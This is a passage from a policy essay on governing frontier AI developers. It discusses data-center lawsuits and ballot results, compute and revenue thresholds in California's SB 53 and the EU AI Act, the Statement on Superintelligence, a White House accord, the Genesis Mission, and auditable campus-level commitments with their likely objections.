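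Residents have gone to court over the process. In one suit, described by The Current GA (2026), they argue that the county should have held a public hearing before it allowed data centers without conditions. Headlines in the Effingham Herald's *OpenAI Paid $773.6 Million for Effingham County Land, Records Show* (2026) mention a third lawsuit, which alleges racketeering, and a request that a judge cancel the land sale. None of these claims depends on whether OpenAI is pursuing AGI.

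On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count cited by Political Wire, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. Capital B reported that the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents mostly objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution. The measures restricted construction in various ways, so the results don't mean that 40 communities banned data centers. They suggest that appeals to national leadership carry little weight with people who live near a proposed site.

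Effingham County's commissioners had planned to vote on OpenAI's site plan that same day but postponed the vote. They approved the plan unanimously on November 17, despite strong opposition at the meeting. According to the Statesboro Herald's *OpenAI site plan for $20-billion Effingham County data center passes* (2026), they also put off until January a proposed moratorium on future data centers. OpenAI needs other approvals before it can build, so the county still has some bargaining power.

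### Why AI laws measure compute and revenue

California and the European Union use quantities that a regulator can measure to decide where their laws on advanced AI apply. Such laws could in principle apply instead to any company that is trying to build superintelligence.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning. The strictest duties apply to developers whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million the year before. These larger companies must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the larger companies.

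The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must tell the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A large campus can pass both compute thresholds quickly. Abilene has the equivalent of about 1.02 million H100 chips, each capable of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak. If a training run achieved 40% of the peak on all of them, it would reach California's threshold after:

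10²⁶ / (1.02 × 10⁶ × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) ≈ 124,000 seconds, or about 34 hours

It would pass the EU's threshold in under four hours. A company can do this calculation before it starts training, and an inspector can repeat it from the number of chips and the hours they ran, without needing to know the company's goals.

Rules triggered by revenue or compute can miss the companies people worry about most. Safe Superintelligence presumably has little or no revenue, so California's strictest duties probably don't apply to it, however much it raises from investors. Compute is an imperfect measure of danger because better methods can produce an equally capable model with fewer operations. Legislators can lower a threshold or add a test of abilities, but they have to keep revising the rules as methods improve.

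A law that depended on stated aims would have worse problems. A company could avoid it by calling its goal "advanced assistants", while a small startup that announced an ambitious goal might fall under it. The EU does use purpose in one exemption, which covers models developed and used solely for scientific research. The word "solely" keeps the exemption narrow, so that commercial laboratories can't qualify just by describing their work as research.

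SB 53 also makes some of a company's own promises enforceable, because a large developer that breaks its published safety plan breaks the law. The developer can still change the plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic replaced its pause pledge in February 2026 and published its reasons the same day, so the law probably allowed the change.

### Acting on the aim itself

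The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". More than 100,000 people have signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

The statement's advantage is that its ban would cover only what the signatories fear, leaving companies free to build medical tools or better translators. A compute threshold covers many harmless models and might miss a dangerous one.

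Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, objected that nobody could turn so vague a statement into policy. As written, it is certainly no law. A legislature would have to supply at least the following:

- A trigger that works before superintelligence exists. A test of the finished system would come too late, so the ban would need a limit on training compute or a set of warning signs in weaker models.
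- A body that decides when scientists agree. It might be a panel of 50 experts, with 40 votes needed to lift the ban.
- A measure of public support, such as a referendum or a vote in Congress.
- Inspectors with access to data centers, because satellite images can show a campus but not what its chips are computing.
- Penalties, and agreements with other countries that have large campuses.

Once a legislature had made these choices, the ban would look much more like SB 53, but with a stricter limit and a license instead of a report. Aguirre, who leads the institute, has already proposed caps on compute. The signatories could fairly reply that a public statement only has to set the direction, and that treaties also begin with a general aim. But until someone supplies the details, a builder could endorse the ban and keep developing its models, saying that the next one falls well short of superintelligence.

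### The White House accord

The US government has chosen voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on December 3 that six of them (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

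In early December the first deadline, for hiring an auditor, was still several weeks away. Whether a company has met it will be easy to check, and easier than whether it has fulfilled its mission. But hiring an auditor is an input, like spending $500 billion. The useful result would be a public finding about whether a company's safeguards work.

The order of the dates is also odd, because an auditor who starts on December 31 will have no common standard to audit against for another month. The companies choose the auditors, and because the commitments are voluntary, they face no fine for missing a deadline. A company that falsely told the public it had hired an auditor could still face a consumer-protection suit, similar to the one California has brought against OpenAI. The government is also a large customer, and its dispute with Anthropic showed how much trouble it can cause for a company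 that displeases it.

### The Genesis Mission

The Genesis Mission is a public project with some of the same ambitions as the private ones. Trump launched it by executive order on November 24, 2025, and put the Department of Energy in charge. The department is to connect the national labs' supercomputers, data and research facilities into one platform on which AI can help with research. The mission's overall goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. That goal has a number and a deadline, but there is no agreed way to tell when science has become twice as productive.

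The executive order has much better goals for the first year, each with a deadline in days:

| Task | Days allowed | Due |
|---|---|---|
| List at least 20 scientific challenges | 60 | January 23, 2026 |
| Identify the computing resources available | 90 | February 22, 2026 |
| Choose initial data and models, and plan to add more | 120 | March 24, 2026 |
| Review the labs' robotic research facilities | 240 | July 22, 2026 |
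| Try to show the platform working on at least one challenge | 270 | August 21, 2026 |

The department announced 26 challenges on February 12, 2026, more than required but 20 days after the deadline. The order only required it to send the list to the president's science adviser by then, so the department may have met the deadline.

The August milestone matters more, but it is harder to establish whether the department met it. The order requires the department to "seek to demonstrate" an initial capability, so a serious but failed attempt would comply. The department reports its progress to the president each year, but the order doesn't require it to publish those reports. Officials could settle the matter by describing publicly what the platform did, on which challenge and when.

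A public project faces outside review that Stargate does not. The Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, can examine the responsible department's spending and results without its permission, and Congress can refuse to fund the next year. If OpenAI misses a milestone, its investors may be just as unhappy, but they don't have to say so publicly.

### One mission sentence rewritten

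OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". For a single campus, such as the one in Georgia, a government could ask for something like the following, where the numbers are only examples.

1. **Compute use.** In every year from 2033, the company will use at least 10% of the campus's chip-hours for research on controlling AI. It will give another 5% to universities and public hospitals free of charge.
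2. **Reporting.** By March 31 each year, it will publish the shares of chip-hours that went to training, safety research, free outside users and paying customers. It will also list every training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.
3. **Audit.** The state will choose an auditor, and the company will pay the bill. The auditor will check the report against the campus's computing logs and electricity meters and publish the findings by June 30.
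4. **Stopping conditions.** An evaluator chosen by the state will test each new model. If the model can break into three of ten protected test networks without human help, and the company's safeguards fail to prevent it, the company will stop training and releasing that model within 24 hours. It may resume when the safeguards pass the same test.
5. **Consequence.** If the company misses a commitment, it will lose a corresponding share of its tax discount.

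An outside auditor could check all of these. A chip-hour is one chip working for an hour, and the software that assigns work to the chips logs who used them and for how long. The auditor could compare the total chip-hours with the electricity bill to see whether anything was missing from the logs.

But the penalty for missing the target is far too weak. The Georgia tax discount is worth about $58 million a year. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt costs $8.5 billion a year, so a full 3.2 GW campus would cost about $27 billion a year, and 15% of its compute about $4.1 billion. If the company set aside only 12%, it would fall short of its commitment by a fifth and lose $11.6 million of its discount, but it would keep compute worth about $816 million. The company would therefore be better off financially if it missed the target. Even losing the whole discount would cost it less than 2% of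 what meeting the commitment would.

Counties are well placed to bargain over jobs, water and taxes, but they have too little to offer to get a commitment about AGI. A state that can withhold a license has more power, and so does a federal government that controls land, export permits and large contracts. The Department of Energy, a partner in OpenAI's Ohio campus, could ask for such a commitment there.

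### What companies would object to

Companies would probably object first that disclosure would reveal trade secrets. A competitor could learn a lot from the share of OpenAI's compute that goes to training, just as Georgia Power says competitors could learn from its contract. The state could address most of this concern by publishing these figures a year late and letting only the auditor see the logs. Keeping the figures secret forever would be harder to justify, because they are the only evidence that the company kept its promise.

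They would also object to the categories, because the same experiment can make a model both safer and more useful. The auditor would need written definitions and the right to examine a sample of the work. Some disputes would remain, as they do over research tax credits.

Competition is a stronger objection. Anthropic gave up its pause pledge partly because it didn't want to stop while its competitors continued, and other companies would object to the stopping conditions for the same reason. A law that covered every developer above a compute threshold would answer this objection within one country, though not for competitors abroad. The conditions would also have to apply to the whole company, not just the campus. Otherwise OpenAI could copy an unfinished model from Georgia to Texas and resume training there the next day.

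Lawyers would worry that specific commitments are easier to sue over, and landlords and lenders would want to know who pays the rent while training is stopped. Both concerns are legitimate, and a company would probably ask for something in return, such as a faster permit.

Finally, a company could object that the five commitments are a poor substitute for its mission. It could keep them all and still build an AI that put millions of people out of work, or miss one in a year when its models helped to cure a disease. This is true, so the commitments should be a minimum, not a replacement for the mission. But a company that makes this objection would have to say what evidence it would accept instead.
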